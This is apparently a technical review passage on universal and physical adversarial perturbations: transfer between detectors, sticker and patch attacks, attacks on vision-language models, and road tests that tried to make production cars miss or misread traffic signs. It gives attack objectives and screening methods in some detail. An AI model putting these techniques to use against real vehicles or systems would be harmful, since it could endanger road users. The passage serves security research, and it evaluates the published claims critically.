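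Park and colleagues mention a theoretical explanation from Moosavi-Dezfooli's group that relates universal perturbations to the curvature of the decision boundary. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images and ran their algorithm again, they got perturbations nearly at right angles to the earlier ones, so there is no single weak direction that a defender could remove. Training VGG-F on a pool of ten universal perturbations lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed one only from 93.7 to 76.2 per cent. After another round with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0 per cent.

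### Do universal perturbations carry features of their own?

Weng and colleagues describe earlier work that found that when a network receives a picture with a universal perturbation added, its output depends mainly on the perturbation, and the picture acts almost like noise. On this view, the perturbation contains a strong feature of its own rather than merely weakening the picture's features.

Park and colleagues tested universal perturbations with ten broad ImageNet classes, aiming each perturbation at one class. When magnified, the perturbations showed recognisable pieces of the target, such as birds or the heads of cats and dogs. To see whether these pieces caused the errors, they cut random squares out of a perturbation and tested each alone. The squares that succeeded most often also looked most like the target.

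They also shifted each perturbation horizontally and vertically. Perturbations made for single images lost all effect after a shift of more than eight pixels, but universal ones kept some of theirs. This is expected, because a perturbation that works on many images should also work on shifted copies of them. If the network treats a shifted scene much like the original, shifting the image one way has the same effect as shifting the perturbation the other way.

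These tests show that the network responds to the pattern as if it were an object. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled images can test whether the pattern also contains information about real objects. Park and colleagues repeated it with single-image and universal perturbations, using random target classes. The network trained on the relabelled images scored 74.5 per cent on real photographs with single-image perturbations and 23.2 per cent with universal ones. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

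Universal perturbations therefore carry some information that holds for real photographs, but much less than ordinary perturbations do. The score fell as more images shared a perturbation, from 57.4 per cent with eight images to 34.3 with 16 and 19.1 with 256. The recognisable shapes became obvious only at about 64 images, after the perturbations had lost most of their useful information. Part of the drop could occur because a network can memorise a pattern that recurs in many training images without learning anything about the class.

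### Faults of the fooling rate

The fooling rate counts every change of label, including changes from a wrong label to the right one. Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation turns five right labels wrong and ten wrong labels right. The fooling rate is 15 per cent, although accuracy has risen from 70 to 75 per cent. For this reason, Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy instead.

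Accuracy under attack has a drawback too, because it reflects mistakes that the model makes without the perturbation. InceptionV1 was wrong on 80.2 per cent of the perturbed images, but also on 30.3 per cent of the unperturbed ones. To avoid both problems, one can measure the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies once they are perturbed. For InceptionV1, this share is at least $(69.7-19.8)/69.7$, or about 72 per cent.

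A fooling rate, like a physical test, needs a control, which here is random noise of the same size. The universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85 per cent of images and the noise fooled it on 10 per cent, so the attack gain is 75 percentage points. If a weak perturbation had a fooling rate of 15 per cent, subtracting the same 10 per cent would remove two-thirds of its apparent effect.

The test images must also be new, meaning that they were not used to make the perturbation. The first table in this section shows hardly any gap between results on old and new images, but those perturbations were made from 10,000 images. A perturbation made from a small set can depend on quirks of those particular images. Shafahi and colleagues found that their attack on Inception-V3 became much stronger on the validation images once the training images outnumbered ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

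### Disruption or a chosen error?

An attacker can achieve a high fooling rate without controlling which label the model outputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet assigned perturbed images from most classes to a few dominant labels. Nobody had chosen those labels, and they might be useless to an attacker who wants a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign.

Weng and colleagues therefore define a separate targeted fooling rate. If $X$ is the set of test images and $X_t$ the images in it that really show the target class $t$,

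$$\text{targeted fooling rate}=\frac{\text{images in }X\setminus X_t\text{ that the model labels }t}{|X|-|X_t|}.$$

Leaving out $X_t$ matters most when there are few classes. Park and colleagues keep those images in their success rate, so with ten classes of equal size, a perturbation with no effect scores about 10 per cent. Under the definition above, it would score close to zero.

The distinction is just as important for vision-language models, which represent pictures and texts as lists of numbers and place matching ones close together. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, compute one perturbation for all images by pushing each image's representation away from its original position and from its caption:

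$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f_I(x_i+\delta),\,f_I(x_i)\big)+\ell\big(f_I(x_i+\delta),\,f_T(y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The functions $f_I$ and $f_T$ turn an image $x_i$ and its caption $y_i$ into representations, and ℓ measures how different two representations are. To avoid finding a pattern that works on only one model, the search combines the current gradient with the previous one and estimates of the next few. A companion attack on the text replaces one word in each caption with a word from a fixed set.

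Zhang and colleagues test their perturbations on matching images with texts, writing captions and locating objects from a description. These tests all measure disruption, since the objective doesn't specify an output that the attacker wants. A targeted test would fix a false caption in advance and count how many perturbed images the model matches with it. The two scores could differ greatly, because many changes push a representation away from the right caption, but far fewer lead to one particular wrong caption. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that perturbations made for single samples are generally more effective, so universality reduces effectiveness on these models too.

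### One pattern for many scenes

A faint perturbation over the whole picture is hard to build, but a patch can be universal as well. The best-known example is the adversarial patch that Brown and colleagues presented in 2017. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, describe it as a small piece of paper that makes a classifier label whatever it lies next to as a toaster. An attacker can compute such a patch by averaging over images and over viewing conditions, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), at the same time:

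$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;t\sim T}\big[\log P\big(y_t\mid A(\delta,x,t)\big)\big],$$

where $A$ pastes the patch δ into scene $x$ with the position, size and angle given by $t$, and $y_t$ is the target class. The average over scenes makes the difference. Yuan and Zhang's patches, which hardly worked on other objects of the same kind, had each been optimised on a single object.

Li and colleagues instead put the pattern on a transparent sticker over the camera lens, so every picture contains the same perturbation and the attacker doesn't have to touch the objects. The sticker is so close to the lens that each printed dot appears as a large, faint blur, which rules out the fine detail of most digital perturbations. The camera image is a blend of scene and pattern, as with a roof decal, except that each dot's opacity fades from the centre of the blur to its edge. They photographed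 50 printed dots to learn what blurs a sticker could produce, then fixed the dots' size and opacity and optimized only their positions and colours, with ten colours to choose from. Gradients were little help from most starting positions, so they tried every position on a grid, one dot at a time, and used gradients only for the final adjustments.

For each test they filmed one object through a printed six-dot sticker, from several angles and distances, and classified 1,000 frames:

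| Object | Target | Target label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| Stop sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Stop sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% |

The paper's summary gives a targeted success rate of 49.6 per cent for physically realisable attacks, but that figure comes from a simulated ten-dot sticker on ImageNet pictures of keyboards. With six dots, the simulated success rate for turning keyboards into mice was 36 per cent. The printed sticker's higher rate of 54.8 per cent comes from a video of one keyboard, while the ImageNet test covers many. The table has no control without the sticker for "space bar". Pictures of keyboards usually contain a space bar, so the classifier might sometimes give that label without the sticker.

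Li and colleagues call their sticker the first universal physical perturbation that they know of, but the toaster patch came earlier and also works across scenes, and Shafahi and colleagues describe it as universal. Each sticker is also designed to make the classifier mistake only one class of object for one target class. A sticker made for keyboards appears in every picture the camera takes, but it wasn't optimized to work on other objects, such as mugs.

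### When the perturbation itself changes

A sticker can slip or fade, and then the camera no longer receives the perturbation that the attacker computed. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, study this case by transforming only the perturbation and adding it to unchanged images. For each randomly chosen transformation, they compute the fooling rate over the test images. They then report the share of transformations for which that rate is above 60 per cent.

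Their algorithm, RobustUAP, takes repeated PGD steps on each batch of images until the perturbation survives enough of the sampled transformations. The main alternative takes a single gradient step per batch, averaged over images and transformations. On ImageNet, with the Inception-v3 network, the results were:

| Changes to the perturbation | Ordinary universal | Single averaged steps | RobustUAP |
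|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Small shifts | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Rotation up to 5°, size, brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| Rotation up to 10°, shifts, shearing, size, brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

The zeros for ordinary universal perturbations mean that the fooling rate never exceeded 60 per cent under any sampled transformation, so a rotated perturbation may still have fooled some images. Some of RobustUAP's lead comes from longer computation. When Xu and Singh limited it to the single-step method's running time, its score on the hardest combination fell from 86.4 to 72.0 per cent.

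An attacker may not know which changes to expect. A perturbation optimised only for fog survived fog in 95.2 per cent of samples but JPEG compression in 3.9 per cent. One optimised for a broad mixture of basic changes to colour, position and frequency survived fog in 78.8 per cent and JPEG compression in 73.3 per cent, although the mixture contained neither.

Xu and Singh also give a probabilistic guarantee. Let $p$ be the true share of transformations that the perturbation survives and $\hat p$ the share in a sample of $n$. If

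$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac2\varphi,\qquad\text{then}\qquad\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|<\psi\big)\ge1-\varphi.$$

With ψ = φ = 0.05, the formula gives $200\ln40$, or 738 samples after rounding up. The measured share is then within 5 percentage points of the true share with at least 95 per cent probability.

The guarantee applies only to a fixed set of images and to transformations drawn from a known distribution. Xu and Singh claim it only for random noise, not for the rotations and other changes in the table. They say they used 738 samples throughout, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/103 after rounding, which suggests that each comes from 103 samples. If so, the same formula gives a margin of about 13 points. RobustUAP's 23-point leads would still be larger than the margin for either score, but its 11-point lead would not.

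Xu and Singh had no equipment for printing fine transparent stickers, so none of these results comes from a camera. In their only physical test, they transmitted a radio perturbation to disturb a model that predicts the state of a wireless channel, while moving a client device between locations. The robust perturbation lowered the median signal-to-noise ratio of the prediction by 4.06 decibels. An ordinary universal perturbation lowered it by 1.91 decibels, hardly more than the 1.84 decibels for random noise.

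### Proven limits on universal attacks

A successful universal perturbation gives a lower bound on the most damage that such perturbations can do. Proofs for single images give an upper bound because, as Shafahi and colleagues point out, a model that resists every separate perturbation within a budget also resists every universal one within it. For example, α,β-CROWN's results for the CIFAR-10 network show that no universal perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can lower its accuracy on the same test images below 35.49 per cent. Certificates for patches also give an upper bound, because they cover every possible pattern, including one that all the photographs share.

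Such limits can be very loose. With a budget of 0.08, each of the three two-pixel images has a perturbation that fools it, so a verifier that checks each image separately can't certify any of them and can't rule out a fooling rate of 100 per cent. The true maximum for a shared perturbation is 67 per cent. To prove this, the verifier has to require $u$ and $v$ to be the same for all three images. Verifying several inputs jointly like this is called relational verification.

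The tighter limit takes much more computation. If 20 ReLU units remain unfixed for each image, a verifier that checks ten images separately has at most about a million sign combinations to consider for each, or ten million in total. If it checks them jointly, there are 200 unfixed units and up to $2^{200}$ combinations, although good bounds can eliminate most of them. A relational proof would also cover only the images it includes. To estimate the fooling rate on new images, one can draw a random sample and apply the formula that gave 738 transformations. If a fixed perturbation changes the labels of half of 738 new images, its true fooling rate is very likely between 45 and 55 per cent, but another perturbation with the same budget could have a higher rate.

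## Does a perturbation carry over to other models and to complete systems?

An attacker who sticks a pattern on a road sign usually doesn't know which network runs in the passing cars, so they have to compute the pattern on a surrogate model and hope it transfers. Even if the pattern transfers, the car may be unaffected, because its software combines many camera frames before it displays anything to the driver.

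### The transfer matrix

Researchers record transfer in a matrix. Each row is a source model, on which they compute the perturbation, and each column is a target model, on which they test it. The diagonal holds the white-box results.

The superpixel study by Bagley and colleagues provides one row of such a matrix, because they computed every patch on YOLOv2 and then tested the patches digitally on seven other person detectors. The table shows that row with one line per target. It gives average precision, which is again 100 without a patch. The YOLOv5 models range from the smallest (n) to the largest (x), and DETR is a transformer-based detector.

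| Target | Random pixels | AdvPatch | Superpixels, 4,000 regions | Superpixels, 3,600 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (the source) | 92.23 | 24.97 | 22.23 | 16.28 |
| YOLOv5n | 91.89 | 34.55 | 27.47 | 33.91 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75 | 33.25 | 37.73 | 44.20 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69 | 74.14 | 62.36 | 66.48 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45 | 75.29 | 67.70 | 69.14 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40 | 80.65 | 78.26 | 77.83 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 68.86 | 71.11 |
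| DETR | 77.68 | 51.22 | 48.89 | 50.61 |

The patches transferred well to the two smallest YOLOv5 models and poorly to the larger ones and to Faster R-CNN. Measuring the drop against a random patch changes this comparison somewhat. The patch with 4,000 regions lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 26 points more than random pixels did, but YOLOv5x's by only 10 more. DETR's score fell 51 points to 48.89, but random pixels alone account for 22 of those points.

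The patch with 3,600 regions was the strongest on YOLOv2, but it did worse than the patch with 4,000 regions on six of the seven other detectors. With only one patch of each kind, this could be chance, but it is what we would expect if the 3,600-region patch had overfitted to its surrogate model.

Bagley and colleagues did not report transfer results from their physical tests because transfer was too poor. They suggest that the perturbations lost effectiveness between the digital file and the camera image, in addition to what they lost between models.

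In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a full matrix of results for eight detectors, each used as both source and target. Their attack, TriPatch, lowers a detector's confidence, shifts its boxes and interferes with the step that removes duplicate boxes. Their table labels the columns as sources, but in the text they describe the columns as targets. On one set of photographs, a patch computed on YOLOv2 leaves Faster R-CNN with a score of 44.25 if the text is right, or 1.15 if the labels are right. The lower score would mean almost perfect transfer.

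The text is more plausible than the labels, because if the labels were right, the YOLOv2 patch would beat every other detector's own white-box patch on those photographs, usually by a wide margin. Even on the text's reading, three of the eight targets did worst against a patch computed on another model. YOLOv3 scored 11.98 with its own patch and 9.42 with one computed on a smaller version of itself. Athalye and colleagues listed a transferred attack beating the white-box one as a warning sign, and here it means at least that the white-box search missed a better patch.

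### Why a perturbation fits its surrogate too closely

The linear argument gives a rough estimate of how much of an attack will transfer. Let $g_a$ be the surrogate's gradient and $g_b$ the target's. A step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient changes the target's loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|g_b\|_2\,S,\qquad S=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|_2\,\|g_b\|_2}.$$

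*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* compares detectors using $S$, the cosine similarity of the two gradients. $S$ is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Since the best possible step would raise the target's loss by $\varepsilon\|g_b\|_2$, $S$ is also the fraction of the white-box effect that carries over.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient is $(3,4)$ and the target's is $(5,0)$. A step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by 3ε, which is 60 per cent of the 5ε that the best step would achieve. The step changes the second pixel more than the first, although the target doesn't respond to the second. Further iterations can make the perturbation overfit the surrogate more, because they follow any slope in the surrogate's loss, whether or not other models share it. In terms of the debate over non-robust features, a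 perturbation should transfer if it exploits patterns that many models have learned from the data, but not if it exploits flaws specific to one model's weights.

### Averaging over several models

An attacker can reduce this overfitting by computing the perturbation on an ensemble, minimising a weighted sum of several models' losses. If a second surrogate has the gradient $(3,-4)$, a perturbation computed on it alone would also transfer 60 per cent of its effect. But the average of the two surrogates' gradients is $(3,0)$, which points in the same direction as the target's because the parts peculiar to each surrogate cancel, leaving only the part they share.

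Averaging the gradients $(3,4)$ and $(3,-4)$ gives a vector of length 3, though each gradient has length 5, because their second components cancel. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* treats such conflicts as the main obstacle to making textures for solid objects, where the attacker has relatively few values to adjust. Its method replaces the surrogates' gradients with perpendicular ones of equal length before adding them. In the example, the gradients become about $(3.54,3.54)$ and $(3.54,-3.54)$, so the length of their average rises from 3 to about 3.54. Doing this separately for small squares of the texture, instead of for the whole texture at once, raised success in simulation from 71 to 82 per cent on unseen convolutional detectors and from 74 to 80 per cent on unseen transformers. Success means that the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50 per cent.

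The choice of surrogates also affects transfer. A second detector adds little if its gradients are nearly the same as the first's, and pairing Faster R-CNN with its close relative Cascade R-CNN gave far worse transfer than more varied pairs did. The paper therefore starts with the two least similar detectors in a pool and keeps adding the one least like those already chosen. Transfer improved up to four surrogates, and a fifth added hardly anything. However, the detectors left in the pool then served as the "black-box" targets, so the selection had already used the targets' gradients, which someone attacking a closed system couldn't do.

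*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles of three detectors. The scores are again average precision, but on everyday photographs, and "unseen" marks a target outside the ensemble.

| Detectors used to compute the patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 (unseen) | 21.00 |
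| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15 (unseen) | 28.30 | 29.03 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 (unseen) |
| All three | 22.91 | 29.40 | 30.65 |

Some of these results are odd. YOLOv5 scored lower against a patch computed without it (28.15) than against one computed partly on it (33.09). Adding Faster R-CNN to the ensemble made the attack on SSD much weaker, raising SSD's score from 21.00 to 30.65. Each row gives a single result, and differences between training runs may matter as much as the choice of detectors.

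Researchers also disagree about how to weight the models. Zhu and colleagues give less weight to detectors with a high loss, which are the ones the patch fools least. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* gives those detectors more weight, as does the min-max method described earlier for viewing conditions. When Zhu and colleagues switched their weighting off, the scores changed by at most 0.4 points, so their experiment is poor evidence for either approach.

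### Momentum and varied inputs

Momentum averages over steps of the search instead of over models. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and follows that total:

$$v^{(k+1)}=\mu\,v^{(k)}+\frac{\nabla_xJ(x^{(k)},y)}{\|\nabla_xJ(x^{(k)},y)\|_1},$$

where μ sets how much of the past to keep. Suppose that μ is 1 and that over three steps the normalised gradient is $(0.5,0.5)$, then $(0.5,-0.5)$, then $(0.5,0.5)$. The total is $(1.5,0.5)$, so the direction that persisted now counts three times as much as the one that flipped. The hope is that slopes which persist along the path belong to broad features that other models share, while those that flip come from small bumps in one model's loss. The attack on vision-language models by Zhang, Bai and Huang combined gradients from several steps for this reason. Patch attacks often get momentum from their optimiser without any special design.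 Bagley and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used versions of Adam, which keeps a running average of the gradient, but neither group measured what it contributed to transfer.

Varying the input works much like expectation over transformation (EOT). It aims to keep the pattern from depending on a few details that only the surrogate responds to. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* hides random blocks of the texture during training. Without this, success fell by 6.8 points on the surrogates, 6.2 on unseen convolutional detectors and 6.6 on unseen transformers. Since the surrogates benefited just as much, hiding blocks seems to strengthen the texture in general rather than help transfer in particular. The same is true of a loss that flattens the detectors' internal features, which the paper recommends for transfer. It raised success by 19 points on the surrogates and 13 to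 15 on unseen detectors.

Zhu and colleagues cut random squares out of their patch during training. This improved the attack by 1.0 point on SSD, which was not used in training, and by 0.2 and 0.6 points on the two surrogate models. A transfer method should help more on unseen models than on surrogates, as this one did, but the effect is tiny.

### Claims of physical transfer

A patch can transfer between detectors on image files, and work in print against its own surrogate, yet fail when it is printed and tested on another detector, as Bagley and colleagues found. A claim of physical transfer therefore needs a test of the printed pattern on a detector that the attacker didn't use, with a neutral pattern for comparison. Three papers from 2026 claim physical transfer.

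Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear a printed square of 24 by 24 centimetres. They tested three distances and three angles, with 20 runs for each combination. The total of 180 runs is respectable, but the distances were 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, much closer than most surveillance cameras are to people. They also compare the patch only with wearing no patch, and describe no test with a plain or random square. Such a test matters because at half a metre, any square of that size covers a good part of what the camera can see of a person. They don't name the detector in their text. If it was the one on which they computed the patch, the experiment tested whether the patch still worked when printed, not whether it transferred to another model.

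Zhu and colleagues used neutral patches only in their digital tests. SSD scored 52.07 with a plain white square and 32.08 with their patch, so the pattern itself lowered an unseen detector's score by about 20 points. With an older patch computed on YOLOv5 alone, SSD scored 37.47. For the printed patch, they show photographs of cars and people with and without it and state that success rates were high, but they give no rates. Well-chosen photographs can show that an attack sometimes works, but not how often.

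*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* has the best evidence of the three. It reports that a 1:18 model car wrapped in printed film achieved success rates of 66 per cent on the surrogates, 73 per cent on unseen convolutional detectors and 71 per cent on unseen transformers. These rates are 9 to 11 percentage points below the simulated ones. The paper doesn't state how many photographs they are based on, or how often the detectors missed the same model car with its normal paint or a random pattern. The small scale is another limitation. Distances of 5 to 40 metres from a real car correspond to 28 centimetres to 2.2 metres from the model, so the print was much smaller than it would be on a street, with far less air between it and the camera.

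The result doesn't contradict Bagley and colleagues' failure, because they used one surrogate and this attack used four. I expect ensembles to make physical transfer more common, but a success rate near 70 per cent needs confirmation on a full-sized object.

The same paper also tested transfer between tasks, which matters because a vehicle may run several kinds of model on the same picture. In simulation, a texture computed on two detectors barely affected SAN, a segmentation model. The overlap between SAN's outline of the car and the true one fell from 84 to 80 per cent. Computing the texture on one detector and another segmentation model instead lowered the overlap to 63 per cent, but made the texture less effective against detectors.

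### A production car in 2019

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) moved from testing separate models to testing a complete commercial system. They tried to make a car misread speed-limit signs without access to its software, and expected fewer than 5 per cent of their signs to work.

To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the researchers displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from various angles, 7 to 15 metres away. They then ran the photographs through a classifier that they hadn't used to compute the signs. They kept about 100 candidates that fooled it in more than 90 per cent of the views in which it classified the normal sign correctly. They chose a smaller set of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past the signs at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour.

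About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and most of those did so on almost every lap. That is a high success rate for an attacker who can screen candidates first, but it greatly overstates how readily such signs transfer without screening. If 40 per cent of the 100 signs that passed screening would have worked, and none of the rejected ones, the overall rate would be under 3 per cent.

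The figure also depends on how success is defined. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, and Morgulis and colleagues counted this as a success. When the car didn't react to a sign at all, they counted it as a failure because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence, although an attacker who wants to hide a sign would be aiming for no reaction.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

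Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported the broadest test of commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. One recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits and one recognized both, for a total of five functions to attack.

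They chose the three published sticker attacks that had already shown physical transfer when hiding signs: a version of RP2 for detectors and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. No code was available, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions roughly matched or exceeded the published white-box results. They computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Across five functions, this gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one in three drives.

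Wang and colleagues ran the tests on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 miles an hour. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. They used the later point for speed limits because all three cars with this function displayed a new limit only then.

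Every car displayed the normal signs on every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid a sign. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign function. Overall success was 6.67 per cent, while the original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9 per cent for RP2, 46.1 for SIB and 89.8 for FTE, or 51.6 on average. The published rates poorly predicted which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest rate but was one of the two attacks that succeeded, while FTE failed in every run even though it had the highest rate and its designers had fooled a commercial car with it.

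With only three runs per combination, a single combination's failure doesn't prove much. Wang and colleagues argue that one can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results never varied. However, a Wilson interval doesn't require variation, and for zero successes in three runs it extends up to 56 per cent. The 30 combinations together give stronger evidence. If each counts as one trial, two successes give an interval from 2 to 21 per cent, well below 51.6 per cent.

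The number of cars the result covers is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models without revealing which four they tested, and their estimate includes all five brands. Based on their sales figures, the four tested brands account for between 19 and 30 per cent, depending on which brand is left out. Even this range assumes that the result for one model holds for every model its maker sells.

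### Cars that remember signs

The cars' memory may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as though the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these three cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

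If a car stores each sign it detects, an attack has to hide the sign at every moment until the car has passed it. If a sticker works from 20 metres but fails at 10, the car detects the sign at 10 metres, stores it and displays it.

| Function | Combinations that hid the sign | Does the car memorise this sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
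| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Memory can't explain all the failures, because all six attacks failed on Car 1, which memorised nothing, and both successes were against a function that memorises. Poor transfer to the cars' detectors must account for some of the failures, but Wang and colleagues couldn't measure how much because they had no access to the detectors' outputs.

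### Hiding a sign and making one appear

Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants a car to report a sign that isn't there. One false detection is then enough. Suppose the car has $m$ separate opportunities to detect a sign on its approach, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hide})=p^m,\qquad P(\text{appear})=1-(1-p)^m.$$

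With 20 such moments, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time at each moment hides it for the whole approach only 12 per cent of the time, because $0.9^{20}=0.12$. An attack that produces a false sign just 10 per cent of the time at each moment gets the car to store one in 88 per cent of approaches. The hiding attack therefore changes what the driver sees far less often, although its success rate in each frame is nine times as high.

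Success usually varies with distance, so Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $n$ segments with success rates $f_1,\dots,f_n$. If the car first detects a normal sign at distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ moments in all, which gives

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^n f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^n(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

SysHA is the system-level success rate for hiding attacks, and SysAA is the rate for appearing attacks. Wang and colleagues printed stop-sign attacks and tested them outdoors against the detectors used to compute them. They averaged SysHA over speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

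| Attack | Lowest success in any 5-metre segment | Average over segments | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10 per cent of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and poor performance over one range of distances is enough to make a hiding attack fail. In transfer tests on six other detectors, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1 per cent by the ordinary measure but only 12.6 per cent by SysHA.

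The ranking of attacks can also reverse at the system level. SIB's white-box hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as its appearing attack by the ordinary measure, but at the system level the appearing attack reached 87.6 per cent and the hiding attack 45.1 per cent. Refinements to an appearing attack may add little at the system level. Placing a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range raised RP2's ordinary score from below 70 to above 80 per cent, but its SysAA only from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

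### Why independence is a simplification

Neighbouring frames show nearly the same view of the sign, in the same light and through the same camera, so an attack that works in one is likely to work in the next. In the extreme case, where an attack either succeeds at all 20 moments or fails at all of them, the hiding attack succeeds in 90 per cent of approaches and the appearing attack in 10 per cent. If the moments are positively correlated, the true rates lie between these figures and those for independent moments, which gives a range of 12 to 90 per cent for hiding and 10 to 88 per cent for appearing.

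At its lower end, the average behind SysHA assumes that steps of 0.05 seconds are independent. This is especially doubtful because a typical camera's frames are that close together. Nobody knows the real storage time. It could be anything up to one second, which was the shortest display in the memory test and was long enough. With RP2's segment rates and a speed of 30 miles an hour, SysHA is 15 per cent if the storage time is one second and 2 per cent if it is half a second.

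The road tests also suggest strong correlation. Covering 50 metres at 5 miles an hour takes about 22 seconds, so each successful attack hid the stop sign for about 66 seconds over three runs. If every second were an independent trial, a 99 per cent success rate per second would give only about a 50 per cent chance of hiding the sign for that long. More likely, the successful stickers matched a persistent weakness in that car's detector and the unsuccessful ones did not.

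The slow test speed may have made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road. At 30 miles an hour, the same 50 metres would take less than 4 seconds. If hiding had an independent 90 per cent chance of success in each second, the sign would stay hidden for the whole distance 9 per cent of the time at the test speed and 68 per cent of the time at 30 miles an hour. Motion blur and a shorter look at the sign would also change the odds, so the 6.67 per cent figure may not hold in traffic.

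For attacks that turn one sign into another, as in the 2019 test, the outcome depends on whether the car's software keeps the first sign it stores or replaces it with a later reading, a question Wang and colleagues left for later work. If the software keeps the first sign, the attack has to succeed at long range, where the sign is only a few pixels wide. If a later reading replaces it, a speed-limit attack has to succeed in the last few metres. The graffiti stickers of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded from 15 feet or more and often failed closer up, so they would suit the first design and might fail on the second.
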